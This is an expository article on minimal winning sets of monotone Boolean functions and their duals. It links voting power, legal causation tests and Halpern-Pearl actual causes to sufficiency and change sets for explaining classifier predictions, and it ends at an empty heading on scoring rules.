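# Minimal Causes of a Monotone Boolean Outcome: How They Are Defined, Counted and Turned into Feature Scores

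## Monotone functions, simple games and minimal winning sets

Many yes-or-no outcomes depend on several inputs. A bill passes or fails depending on who votes for it, a bank's software approves or refuses a loan based on the applicant's record, and a database query is true or false depending on the facts in the database. People often want to divide the credit for a known outcome among its inputs. Machine-learning researchers call this task feature attribution. Each feature, or model input, gets a score for its contribution to one prediction. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes feature attribution from explanations that name a subset of features sufficient to preserve or change the prediction. The study of minimal causes connects the two approaches by first listing the smallest sets of inputs that suffice for the outcome,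 then scoring each input by the sets it belongs to.

A simpler method is to remove one input at a time and check whether the outcome changes. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to scoring rules for explaining AI systems, calls the result the counterfactual value of an input. This method fails when an outcome has more than one sufficient reason. In a loan example from *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023), the bank approves anyone over 20 who wants the money for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant aged 30 who wants an education loan, has a score of 750 and holds 60,000 meets every condition. The bank would still approve the loan if any one of these features were removed, so all four score zero. The smallest sufficient sets, {age, purpose},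 {credit score} and {bank balance}, are more informative because they show that the credit score is enough alone and that age works only together with purpose.

The mathematics of such sets comes largely from the theory of voting, where scholars have long measured how much power a voting rule gives each member of an assembly. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that a feature's importance is much closer to voting power than to a player's share in an arbitrary cooperative game, the model behind the most popular attribution tools.

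### Definitions

Let N = {1, …, n} be a set of features, and let v be a function that gives every subset S of N the value 0 ("no") or 1 ("yes"). We can also write v as a Boolean function f(x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is in S and 0 otherwise. The function is monotone if v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S is contained in T, so adding features never turns a yes into a no. This condition is natural for voting, because a proposal that passes with the support of some group should not fail when more people support it.

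A simple game is a monotone function of this kind with v(∅) = 0 and v(N) = 1. Kurz and Tautenhahn (2010) point out in *On Dedekind's Problem for Complete Simple Games* that these two requirements rule out only the constant functions. Simple games are therefore exactly the non-constant monotone Boolean functions. Game theorists call the features players and the subsets coalitions. A set S wins if v(S) = 1 and loses otherwise.

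A winning set is minimal if all its proper subsets lose. A member of a winning set is critical in it if the set loses without that member. Holler (2011), in *Pathology or Revelation?*, defines a minimal winning set as one in which every member is critical. The two definitions are equivalent in a simple game because every proper subset of a winning set is contained in a subset with just one member removed. If all of these larger subsets lose, then by monotonicity every set inside them loses too. "Minimal cause" means a minimal winning set of whichever game one is scoring.

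A player is null if it belongs to no minimal winning set. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio (2025), in *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games*, define a null player as one who is never critical, which is equivalent. Every member of a minimal winning set is critical in that set. Conversely, if player i is critical in a winning set S, then S contains a minimal winning set, which must include i because otherwise S would still win without i. In a parliament with a quota of 51 and parties of 40, 30, 25 and 5 seats, the minimal winning sets are the pairs of the three larger parties, so the smallest party is null.

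That parliament is a weighted game, in which each player has a weight and a set wins if its total weight reaches the quota. It is usually written with the quota first, as [51; 40, 30, 25, 5]. Freixas, Freixas and Kurz (2016), in *Characterization of threshold functions*, write the United Nations Security Council this way, leaving abstention aside. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. This is equivalent to a quota of 39, with a weight of 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each other member. All five permanent members and four others have a total weight of exactly 39, while four permanent members and all ten others total 38.

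Many simple games have no such weights. Freixas and colleagues describe a family of two parents and two children that accepts a plan if at least one parent and at least one child agree. The family can be split into two parent-and-child pairs, each of which wins, so the four weights must total at least twice the quota. But the two parents alone lose, and so do the two children, so the same weights must total less than twice the quota.

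### Why the minimal winning sets determine the function

Take any winning set and remove members one at a time for as long as it keeps winning. The process must stop, and it stops at a minimal winning set. In the other direction, monotonicity makes every set that contains a minimal winning set win. Hence

v(S) = 1 exactly when S contains at least one minimal winning set.

The list of minimal winning sets therefore determines the value of v on all 2ⁿ subsets. No set on the list contains another, which makes the list an antichain, and any non-empty antichain of non-empty sets defines a simple game. According to the figures Kurz and Tautenhahn collect, there are 7,581 monotone functions of five variables. Excluding the two constant functions leaves 7,579 simple games on five players.

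The boxed statement above can be written as a Boolean formula that joins the variables of each minimal winning set with "and", then joins the resulting terms with "or". A term is an implicant of f if f is true whenever the term is, and a prime implicant if no shorter part of it is also an implicant. The prime implicants of a monotone function are exactly its minimal winning sets. Eiter, Gottlob and Makino note in *New Results on Monotone Dualization and Generating Hypergraph Transversals* that none of them contains a negated variable.

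The formula is also the shortest "or of ands" for f. Take any other expression of that form, even one with negations, and let M be a minimal winning set. If only the variables in M are on, f is true, so some term of the expression is true. Let P be the set of variables that this term requires to be on. P lies inside M, and the term remains true if only P is on, so P wins. Because M is minimal, P = M. Every "or of ands" for f therefore has a separate term for each minimal winning set, and that term includes all the set's members.

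### A game with quota 51

In *Local Monotonicity of Power*, Holler and Napel (2003) use a game with a quota of 51 and five players whose weights are 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, like five parties in a parliament of 100 seats. Holler calls the game notorious because of the scores that some voting indices give its second player.

Start with the sets that include player 1, who brings 35 and needs 16 more. Player 2 supplies that alone. A single player of weight 15 falls one short, so without player 2 it takes two of them. Without player 1 the other four have 65 between them, and the loss of any one leaves at most 50, so all four must join. The minimal winning sets are

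{1,2}, {1,3,4}, {1,3,5}, {1,4,5} and {2,3,4,5},

and the shortest formula is

f = x₁x₂ ∨ x₁x₃x₄ ∨ x₁x₃x₅ ∨ x₁x₄x₅ ∨ x₂x₃x₄x₅.

Of the 32 subsets, 13 win, and these five sets generate all of them. Every player appears in at least one of the five, so none is null. Which players are critical depends on the set. Only players 1 and 2 are critical in {1,2,3}, and only player 1 is critical in {1,3,4,5}. Nobody is critical in the full set of five, so here too the one-at-a-time method gives everyone zero.

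### The dual game

One can also ask which sets are able to prevent the outcome. The dual game answers this. A set wins in the dual exactly when its complement loses in the original game:

vᵈ(S) = 1 − v(N∖S).

The dual vᵈ is also a simple game. It is monotone because a larger S has a smaller complement, and it still takes the value 0 on the empty set and 1 on the full set. The dual of the dual is the original game.

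The minimal winning sets of the two games determine each other through hitting sets. A hitting set of a family of sets, also called a transversal, shares at least one member with every set in the family. The proof is a chain of equivalent statements:

1. S wins in the dual game.
2. N∖S loses in the original game.
3. N∖S contains no minimal winning set of the original game.
4. Every minimal winning set of the original game has a member in S.

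The last statement means that S is a hitting set. So the winning sets of the dual are the hitting sets of the original minimal winning sets, and the minimal winning sets of the dual are the minimal hitting sets. Because the dual of the dual is the original game, the original minimal winning sets are also the minimal hitting sets of the dual's minimal winning sets. *Read-once functions* (Golumbic and Gurvich) gives this as one of several equivalent descriptions of duality, and *On the Complexity of the Decisive Problem* (Polyméris and Riquelme, 2013) defines the dual game through hitting sets.

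In the game with quota 51, a set's complement loses when it weighs at most 50, which happens when the set itself weighs at least 50. The dual therefore has the same weights and a quota of 50. Player 1 now needs only 15 more, so any partner will do, and player 2 can win with two of the lightest players. The dual has seven minimal winning sets:

{1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {1,5}, {2,3,4}, {2,3,5} and {2,4,5}.

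{2,3,4} meets every set in the original list: it shares 2 with {1,2}, 3 with {1,3,4} and {1,3,5}, 4 with {1,4,5}, and all three of its members with {2,3,4,5}. {3,4,5} does not qualify because it has no member in common with {1,2}, and players 1 and 2 can win without the other three.

The seven sets also give a second formula for the same function f, this time an "and of ors":

f = (x₁∨x₂)(x₁∨x₃)(x₁∨x₄)(x₁∨x₅)(x₂∨x₃∨x₄)(x₂∨x₃∨x₅)(x₂∨x₄∨x₅).

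Each bracket requires at least one member of a dual minimal set to be on. *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman--Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (2026) derives the same pair of formulas from De Morgan's law, the rule that negation swaps "and" and "or".

The original game and its dual differ here because of ties. Six sets weigh exactly 50, and they form three complementary pairs, such as {1,3} and {2,4,5}. Neither set in a pair can pass a proposal, but each can stop the other from passing one. *The topology of simple games* (2025) uses "blocking coalition" only for sets like these, which lose and whose complements also lose. The dual has 19 winning sets, the 13 original ones and the six ties. A game without ties and without disjoint winning sets is its own dual, and voting theorists call it decisive. An example is Holler and Napel's parliament with shares of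 45, 35 and 20 per cent and simple majority rule. Any two parties win, and the minimal hitting sets of the three pairs are the same three pairs.

The two lists can differ greatly. The Security Council game has 210 minimal winning sets, each consisting of the five permanent members and four of the ten others. Its dual has 125, consisting of each permanent member alone and each group of seven non-permanent members.

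So a score that counts how many minimal causes a member belongs to can differ greatly between a game and its dual. Holler discusses a committee of five, taken from work by Braham and van Hees, in which an outcome x comes about if member 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do. If x is the pollution of a lake, there are five minimal causes, and member 1 belongs only to {1}. Keeping the lake clean is the dual game. It has six minimal causes, each made up of member 1 and two of the others, so member 1 belongs to all of them.

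### Three vocabularies

Voting theorists, logicians and researchers who explain machine-learning models came across these objects independently and gave them different names. Freixas and colleagues list the matching terms for voting and Boolean functions. Létoffé and colleagues make the link to explanation by treating a set of features as a coalition whose members keep their actual values. The coalition wins if those values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

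| Voting | Boolean functions | Explanation of a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| player, voter | variable | feature |
| winning coalition | true vector | sufficient set of features |
| minimal winning coalition | minimal true vector, prime implicant | minimal sufficient set, abductive explanation |
| minimal winning coalition of the dual | prime implicant of the dual function | minimal change set, contrastive explanation |
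| null player | irrelevant variable | irrelevant feature |
| weighted game | threshold function | (no special term) |

The fourth row follows from the definition of the dual. A change set is a set of features that can be altered to reverse the prediction while the rest keep their values. This is possible exactly when the rest are not sufficient, so the change sets are the winning sets of the dual game. Létoffé and colleagues trace the resulting hitting-set relation between the two kinds of explanation to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems. In the loan example, the minimal change sets are {age, credit score, bank balance} and {purpose, credit score, bank balance}. Turning the approval into a refusal therefore requires making the credit score, the bank balance and one of the two conditions for an education loan fail.

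Database researchers call a feature a fact and a minimal winning set a minimal support. The meaning of "essential" varies across the literature. Freixas and colleagues translate "essential variable" as a player with a veto, one who belongs to every winning set. Golumbic and Gurvich assume that all variables are essential, and they clearly do not mean that every player has a veto.

### What goes wrong without monotonicity

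A database of three facts shows how much depends on monotonicity. Bienvenu and Figueira (2026), in *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation*, take two recipes for matelote, a fish stew. The facts are

- a: matelote meunière contains fish
- b: matelote pochouse contains fish
- c: matelote pochouse contains meat

and the query asks whether some recipe has fish but no meat. On a set of facts its value is a ∨ (b ∧ ¬c). With all three facts present the answer is yes, thanks to the meunière.

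The smallest sets that make the query true are {a} and {b}. The set {b,c} contains {b} but makes the query false, so containing a minimal set no longer guarantees that the query is true. The minimal sets also no longer determine the function, because the monotone function a ∨ b has the same minimal sets but is true on {b,c}. The worst consequence for attribution is that b would receive credit for appearing in a minimal set, although the pochouse contains meat and has nothing to do with the answer.

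A set that makes a function true can be called minimal if removing any single member makes the function false or, more strictly, if every proper subset makes it false. These definitions can disagree when the function is not monotone. For example, take a function of three inputs that is true when an odd number of them are on. The full set {1,2,3} makes it true, and removing any one member makes it false, so every member is critical and the set meets the first definition. It fails the second because {1} also makes the function true. *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (2012) uses the single-removal test, and represents a game by the resulting sets only if the game is monotone.

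Bienvenu and Figueira conclude that queries with negation have no unique sensible notion of explanation, and they develop two. The first counts absent facts as well as present ones. The explanation for the fish query is then that the meunière contains fish and that the database has no entry saying it contains meat. This makes the problem monotone again, but it also gives credit to facts that are not in the database, and the number of these may be enormous. The second uses only present facts, and accepts a set only if the recipe that satisfies the query within the set still satisfies it in the full database. This accepts {a} and rejects {b}. An earlier measure by Reshef, Kimelfeld and Livshits gives b a non-zero score, because adding b to some parts of the database changes the answer.

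Explanations of classifiers avoid the difficulty in another way, by using the game of sufficient sets, which is monotone even when the model is not. If fixing some features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, fixing more features at their actual values still guarantees it. The full set of features always wins, and the empty set loses unless the model gives the same output for every input. Any model with at least two possible outputs therefore yields a simple game for each prediction it makes.

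## How a model's decision yields minimal causes

Suppose a function f maps n features to an output, and we want to explain its output f(x) for one input x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The features can be numbers, categories or yes-or-no values, and f need not be monotone. We can turn this prediction into a simple game in two ways. In one game, a set of features wins if knowing their values in x is enough to determine the output. In the other, a set wins if changing the values of its features can change the output.

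### The sufficiency game and the change game

A set S wins the sufficiency game if its actual values guarantee the output:

s(S) = 1 exactly when f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S.

S wins the change game if altering its values can reverse the output:

c(S) = 1 exactly when f(y) ≠ f(x) for some input y that agrees with x outside S.

The minimal winning sets of the two games are the minimal sufficient sets and the minimal change sets. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021) set up the change game in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* for models that output 0 or 1. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) define both kinds of set in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* for models with any number of classes. For models that predict a number, they treat two outputs as the same if the outputs differ by no more than a chosen threshold. Each change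 set also lists the features to alter in an adversarial example, which security researchers study and which is a modified input that the model classifies differently.

The sufficiency game and the change game are both monotone for any f. If fixing the features in S guarantees the output, fixing more features still guarantees it. If changing features in S can reverse the output, it still can when more features are allowed to change, because the extra features can keep their values.

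The games are also dual. Altering the features in S can reverse the output exactly when the remaining features do not guarantee that output, so c(S) = 1 − s(N∖S). It follows that the minimal winning sets of each game are the minimal hitting sets of the other game's minimal winning sets.

The construction also applies to functions with no natural direction, such as the lamp example in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015). The lamp has three switches, A, B and C, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it is on when at least two switches are in the same position. A is at 1 and both B and C are at −1, so the lamp is on. Moving either B or C to 0 turns it off. Moving A alone never does, because B and C still match. The minimal change sets are therefore {B} and {C}, the only minimal sufficient set is {B, C}, and A is null.

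A game and its dual have the same null features, because if i is critical in a winning set S of either game, then i is critical in (N∖S) ∪ {i} in the other. The two lists of explanations therefore mention the same features, even though the lists may look quite different.

### When the voting game comes back

For a monotone f with yes-or-no features, the two games are closely related to the voting game that f defines. Let A be the set of features that are on in x, and suppose the output is yes. Since f is monotone, a set S guarantees the yes exactly when the output stays yes with every feature outside S turned off, which means that S ∩ A wins the voting game. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal winning sets inside A. If every feature is on, the sufficiency game is the voting game and the change game is its dual.

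If the output is no, the best way to reverse it by altering S is to turn on every feature in S. This works exactly when A ∪ S wins. When every feature starts off, the change game is the same as the voting game. Biradar and colleagues use this case to convert any weighted voting game into a model and an instance to explain.

Between these extremes, the games depend on who voted yes. In the game with quota 51 and weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, the proposal passes with 70 if players 1, 2 and 3 vote yes. The only minimal sufficient set is {1,2}, so player 3 gets no credit despite voting yes. If only player 1 votes yes, the proposal fails with 35, and the minimal change sets are {2}, {3,4}, {3,5} and {4,5}.

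### A refused loan

Biradar and colleagues work through a model that approves a loan if the applicant meets any one of four rules. Their applicant is 22, wants to buy real estate, has a credit score of 0 and 50,000 in the bank, and meets none of the rules.

| Rule for approval | Features on which the applicant fails it |
|---|---|
| under 20, and borrowing for education | Age, Purpose |
| over 30, buying real estate, and credit score above 700 | Age, Credit |
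| credit score above 700, and more than 300,000 in the bank | Bank, Credit |
| over 25, and more than 1,000,000 in the bank | Age, Bank |

To reverse the refusal, one must make some rule true, which means altering every feature on which the applicant fails that rule. No pair in the right-hand column contains another, so the minimal change sets are

{Age, Purpose}, {Age, Credit}, {Bank, Credit} and {Age, Bank}.

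The model is not monotone in age, since being young helps with education loans and hurts with the others. The change sets don't show this because they list only which features to alter, not the direction of the change. Age has to fall below 20 for {Age, Purpose} to work and rise above 30 for {Age, Credit}.

The minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of these four pairs. A hitting set that contains Age already meets three of them and needs only Bank or Credit to meet the fourth. A hitting set without Age must contain the partner of Age in each of its three pairs, so it needs Purpose, Credit and Bank. This gives

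{Age, Bank}, {Age, Credit} and {Purpose, Bank, Credit}.

The result agrees with the rules. At age 22 the applicant fails the first, second and fourth rules whatever else changes, and either the low balance or the low credit score blocks the third. If age can vary, the purpose blocks the first rule, the credit score blocks the second and third, and the balance blocks the fourth.

Of the 16 subsets, 7 win the sufficiency game and 9 win the change game. The two extra subsets are {Age, Purpose} and {Bank, Credit}, which are each other's complements. Changing either pair can reverse the refusal, but fixing either pair does not guarantee the refusal.

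Which feature looks most important depends on the game. Age belongs to three of the four minimal change sets, more than any other feature, but it ties with Bank and Credit in the minimal sufficient sets, where each belongs to two of the three. An applicant who asks which changes could have reversed the rejection would therefore get a different ranking from one who asks what was enough to cause it.

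The sets also change when the model changes. Biradar and colleagues consider a version with only the first two rules. Its minimal change sets are {Age, Purpose} and {Age, Credit}, so its minimal sufficient sets are {Age} and {Purpose, Credit}. The bank balance is now null, and being 22 is enough for a refusal.

### Necessary parts of sufficient conditions

Philosophers arrived at similar sets while trying to define a cause. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discusses a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was neither necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, nor sufficient, since the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. Mackie calls it an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", or an INUS condition. He writes the complete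 condition for the fire as "ABC or DEF or GHI or …", where each group of letters is a minimal sufficient condition. This formula has the same form as the shortest "or of ands" for a monotone function, except that some of its letters can stand for absences.

"Necessary" is a little strong here, as Mackie points out, because another factor could take the part's place. In {Age, Bank}, for example, Credit could replace Bank. The part only has to be critical, meaning that the remaining members are not sufficient without it. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, gives Mackie's later wording, from 1974, as an "insufficient but non-redundant part".

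Mackie requires more than this before saying that A caused P. First, A must be present, along with the rest of a minimal sufficient condition that contains it, so A belongs to a minimal sufficient set of actual values. Second, every minimal sufficient condition that does not contain A must be absent. In the loan example, all three minimal sufficient sets are present, and each of the four features is missing from at least one of them. No feature meets the second requirement, so under Mackie's full analysis none of the four caused the refusal.

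A feature that does meet it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, so altering that feature alone can reverse the outcome. Mackie's example is a wicket-keeper in cricket who gets injured. His team has to do without his batting, and his substitute drops a catch. Either is enough to make the team lose the match. The defeat therefore has two sufficient conditions, but the injury is part of both, so Mackie is willing to call it the cause.

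Lawyers test for this kind of dependence with the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. The test amounts to changing one input at a time, so it too can fail when an outcome is overdetermined, that is, when more than one sufficient condition is present. Suppose seven factories each release one unit of pollution into a river, and five units are enough to do harm. The harm would still have occurred if any one factory had released nothing, so no factory passes the but-for test. The minimal sufficient sets are the 21 groups of five factories, and the minimal change sets are the 35 groups of three. Each factory belongs to 15 groups of each kind.

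The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", deals with such cases. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* attributes it to a 1985 article by Richard Wright, who built on Mackie and on a nearly identical test by Hart and Honoré. In *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, Wright describes it as an analysis of "weak necessity", in which an element must be necessary for the sufficiency of some set but need not be necessary for the outcome. As Halpern (2008) states the test in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, A is a cause of B if some set of events that actually occurred contains A, is sufficient for B, and is not sufficient without A. For the feature values of an input, this is the same as being critical in some winning set of the sufficiency game. A feature therefore passes the NESS test exactly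 when it is not null, and all seven factories pass.

Halpern mainly objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. In one of Wright's cases, Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Poisoning the tea and drinking it together seem sufficient for death, so the poisoning seems to pass the test even though the shot killed her. Wright replies that the poison is a cause only if Victoria was alive when it took effect. Halpern answers that the poisoning and the drinking are still sufficient without this condition, because Victoria dies whether or not it is met.

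For a classifier, "sufficient" has an exact meaning because the sufficiency game checks every input that agrees with x on the features in the set, but the problem of the order of events remains. Suppose a program immediately approves anyone with a good credit score and checks the bank balance only if the score is poor. For an applicant with a good score and a large balance, {Credit} and {Bank} are both minimal sufficient sets, even though the program never read the balance. Both games depend only on f, so they are the same for this program and one that checks the balance first.

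### Actual causes and the choice of but-for sets

Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to capture such distinctions with structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on the others. Their definition of an actual cause has three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. All three require that the cause and the outcome actually happened, and that changing the cause reverses the outcome under some contingency, meaning a setting of other variables. They also require that no smaller part of the cause meets these conditions.

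The versions differ in the contingencies they allow. In 2001 and 2005, Halpern and Pearl let other variables be changed from their actual values, provided the outcome still occurs with those changes when the cause keeps its actual value. The 2005 version requires this to hold even if only some of those variables are changed. In 2015, Halpern allowed other variables only to be held at their actual values.

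The definitions give different causes for a forest fire when lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the lightning and the match are each a cause, because the fire depends on each in the contingency where the other doesn't occur. The 2015 definition doesn't allow these contingencies, so the only cause is the lightning and the match together.

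So whether a cause can contain several variables depends on the version, and sometimes on whether the variables affect each other.

| Definition | Causes with several variables, in general | When the candidate variables do not respond to others |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 | never | never |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | possible | never |
| Halpern, 2015 | possible | possible |

Eiter and Lukasiewicz, and separately Hopkins, proved the result for the 2001 definition. Halpern and Pearl claimed that it also held for their 2005 definition, but in 2008 Halpern found a counterexample. Voters A and B both vote for a candidate, and two optical scanners record B's vote. A has access to the scanners and would set them to 0 if he voted against her. She wins if A votes for her or if both scanners read 1. In the contingency where A votes against her, she loses if only one scanner is held at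 1, because A resets the other, but she wins if both are held at 1. The two readings together are therefore a cause of her victory, and neither is a cause by itself. The example depends on A's vote affecting the scanners. Halpern also proved that a cause cannot contain several variables if none of them depends on variables outside the set of candidate causes.

Biradar and colleagues use the minimal change sets, which they call but-for causes. They reject actual causes because these are single variables, which would hide how features work together. They refer to the 2005 definition of actual causes, but the proof they cite is for the 2001 definition. Their conclusion is still right for their setting because they assume that no feature causally affects another.

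Another drawback of the older definitions for attribution is that they can count a null feature as a cause. In the lamp example, switch A is a cause under both the 2001 and the 2005 definitions because its position matters in some contingency. In an election example that Halpern takes from Livengood, a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate gets none. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, one of the runner-up's two voters could have forced a tie by switching to the third candidate too. The older definitions therefore count those two voters as causes of the victory they voted against. Both voters are null in the change game, where any eight of the winner's supporters can reverse the result by switching to the runner-up, and no set with fewer than eight of them can.

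If the only variables are the features and the output, and no feature affects another, the actual causes under the 2015 definition are exactly the minimal change sets. Freezing some features at their actual values makes no difference, because they would have kept those values anyway. A set of features is therefore an actual cause if it passes the but-for test, meaning that changing those features can reverse the output, and no smaller set within it also passes. Halpern presents this definition as the best of the three in his book *Actual Causality*, according to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review.

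This correspondence holds only when the model has no variables besides the inputs and output. Halpern adds three variables to the forest fire example, which record whether the fire started through lightning only, the match only, or both. If the first two are held at "no", removing the lightning prevents the fire, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself. A causal model that describes how a classifier reached its answer could therefore give different causes from one that contains only inputs and output.

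### Facts that are always present

In Halpern's models, some variables belong to the background and can never be causes, so oxygen gets no share of the blame for the forest fire if it is treated as background. Databases allow a similar choice. Each fact is a yes-or-no feature, the query is f, and the actual database is the input with every fact present. For a monotone query, a set of facts wins the sufficiency game if the query is true on those facts alone. The minimal winning sets are the minimal supports, and the change sets are the sets of facts whose deletion makes the query false.

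Take a shop that asks whether any customer has ordered a recalled product. Its database records that Ana ordered a kettle and a heater, that Ben ordered a kettle, and that the manufacturer has recalled both products. There are three minimal supports:

- Ana's kettle order and the kettle recall
- Ben's kettle order and the kettle recall
- Ana's heater order and the heater recall

If the shop treats the recalls as always present, each of the three orders is a minimal support by itself. If it treats the orders as always present instead, each of the two recalls is. In general, when the facts in a set E are always present, a set S wins if S ∪ E makes the query true. Removing the members of E from every minimal support, then dropping any set that contains another, gives the new minimal supports. If E makes the query true by itself, the game is constant and there is nothing to attribute.

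The data do not determine this choice. It corresponds to what Mackie calls the causal field, the range of cases among which a cause has to make a difference. The question of what causes influenza has different answers for people in general and for people already exposed to the virus, because a feature that never varies within the field cannot explain a difference in outcomes there.

### Features that depend on each other, and inputs that cannot occur

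Both games let each feature vary freely while the others stay fixed. Biradar and colleagues acknowledge that assuming no causal links between features makes their method less general. Suppose education affects income, and a model takes both as inputs but uses only income. Education is then null in both games, although a different education might have led to a different income and so a different decision. They reply that the true links between features are usually unknown, and that a method requiring them would apply to far fewer models. This is a reasonable answer when explaining what the model does with its inputs, but it does not cover claims about what would have happened if the applicant's circumstances had been different.

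Free variation also allows inputs that nobody could submit. In the loan example, {Age, Purpose} works only if the applicant becomes younger than 20. The definitions of s and c can exclude such inputs by restricting y to a set of allowed inputs that includes x. The proofs of monotonicity and duality need no changes, since they only compare where inputs agree with x.

If age can only go up from 22, the first approval rule cannot be met, and the minimal change sets are {Age, Credit}, {Bank, Credit} and {Age, Bank}. The minimal sufficient sets are the same three pairs, and Purpose is now null. This list is better for someone advising the applicant. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats teenagers still needs the first rule, and so should allow younger ages.

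Constraints can also give credit to features that the model ignores. If a form asks for both age and year of birth but the model uses only age, year of birth is null when the two vary freely. If the two must be consistent, neither can change without the other. Fixing the year of birth then fixes the age, so {Year of birth} is a minimal sufficient set wherever {Age} is one.

Some inputs are possible but far-fetched. In a case that Halpern takes from Hitchcock and Hiddleston, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The absence of poison and the antidote are each sufficient for survival, just as the lightning and the match were each sufficient for the fire. Any definition based only on the equations, and any score based on minimal causes, must therefore treat the two cases alike, even though few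 people would say that the antidote saved the victim.

Halpern addresses this problem by ranking possible situations by how normal they are and considering only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. A world with poisoned coffee is less normal than the actual one, so the antidote is not a cause. For a classifier, this further restricts the allowed inputs, and the games remain monotone. But the ranking has to come from outside the model, and people may disagree about it.

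Restricting the inputs to a sample of data is more practical. Létoffé and colleagues distinguish explanations that use a logical description of the model from those that use only a sample of its behaviour. Allowing only x and the rows of a dataset, with the model's output for each, excludes most strange combinations of feature values, and both games are still monotone.

The errors this introduces all come from rows missing from the sample. A change set found in the sample is real, since an actual row demonstrates it, though a smaller one may exist. A sufficient set found in the sample may not be sufficient, because the counterexample may be missing from the data. The risk is greatest with numerical features. If no other applicant in the sample has exactly 50,000 in the bank, {Bank} counts as sufficient for the refusal, whether or not the model would refuse every applicant with that balance.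 Sorting balances into bands reduces the problem but requires someone to choose the bands.

### Guarantees that hold only most of the time

Even with sensible inputs, a guarantee without exceptions can be hard to get. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes the common complaint that strict sufficient sets become so large that they explain little. The usual response is to replace the strict guarantee with a probability. A set S is δ-sufficient if, when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest are random, the output stays the same with probability at least δ. Users can then accept less precision in return for a smaller explanation (Biradar et al., 2023).

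With a probability threshold δ, monotonicity can fail, meaning that fixing another feature can turn a winning set into a losing one. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a job, except people who have debts and no guarantor. An applicant has a job, debts and a guarantor, and gets the loan. Let each feature be yes or no with equal probability, independently of the others. If only the job is fixed, the probability of approval is 0.75, because three of the four combinations of the other features lead to approval. Fixing the debts as well lowers it to 0.5, and adding the guarantor raises it to 1. With δ = 0.7, {job} wins, {job, debts} loses and the full set wins.

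The minimal sets therefore no longer determine the game, as with database queries that contain negation. The expected-value game behind SHAP, a popular attribution tool, has the same defect. Biradar and colleagues warn that scores based on minimal causes become meaningless with such a value function.

The duality between sufficient sets and change sets also depends on the thresholds used. A set fails to be δ-sufficient when randomising the other features changes the output with probability greater than 1 − δ, so the natural dual of 0.9-sufficiency is a change that happens more than 10 per cent of the time. Bassan and colleagues define a δ-contrastive set by a change with probability at least δ, so their two kinds of set are not dual at the same threshold, except by coincidence.

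Averaging over all inputs, instead of considering one input x, restores monotonicity. The average probability that the output stays the same when the features in S are fixed provably never falls as S grows. The same is true of the corresponding average for change sets.

Given the values on S, x and the random input are independent draws from the same distribution. If the output is c with probability p(c), their outputs agree with probability equal to the sum of p(c)² over all c. Fixing another feature splits each p(c) into several values whose average is p(c). The average of their squares is at least p(c)², so the probability of agreement does not fall on average. In the bank example, this probability is 0.8125 for {job}, and adding debts raises it to 0.875.

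Setting a threshold on this average again gives a simple game with well-defined minimal causes. Bassan and colleagues report that a threshold of 1 gives exactly one minimal sufficient set, consisting of every feature that is not strictly redundant. But the game now describes the model's behaviour across all inputs. Averaging over other applicants does not change the fact that, for the applicant with debts and a guarantor, learning about the debts makes approval less certain.

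## Three ways to score a feature from its minimal causes

The loan example's four minimal change sets are easy to read through, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. Biradar and colleagues argue that showing people a few hand-picked causes would hide much of what they want to know, so they use the whole list to give each feature a single score. The score can depend on how many causes contain the feature, how small those causes are, or both.

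Let M be the list of minimal causes of whichever game one is scoring, and let Mᵢ be the causes on the list that contain feature i. The three rules are:

- Holler-Packel count: |Mᵢ|, the number of minimal causes that contain i.
- Deegan-Packel score: the sum of 1/|S| over every cause S in Mᵢ.
- Responsibility index: 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest cause in Mᵢ, or 0 if Mᵢ is empty.

Suppose a feature belongs to one minimal cause of size two and two of size three. Its Holler-Packel count is 3, its Deegan-Packel score is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 7/6, and its responsibility index is 1/2. Null features score zero under all three rules.

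### Splitting a prize or enjoying it together

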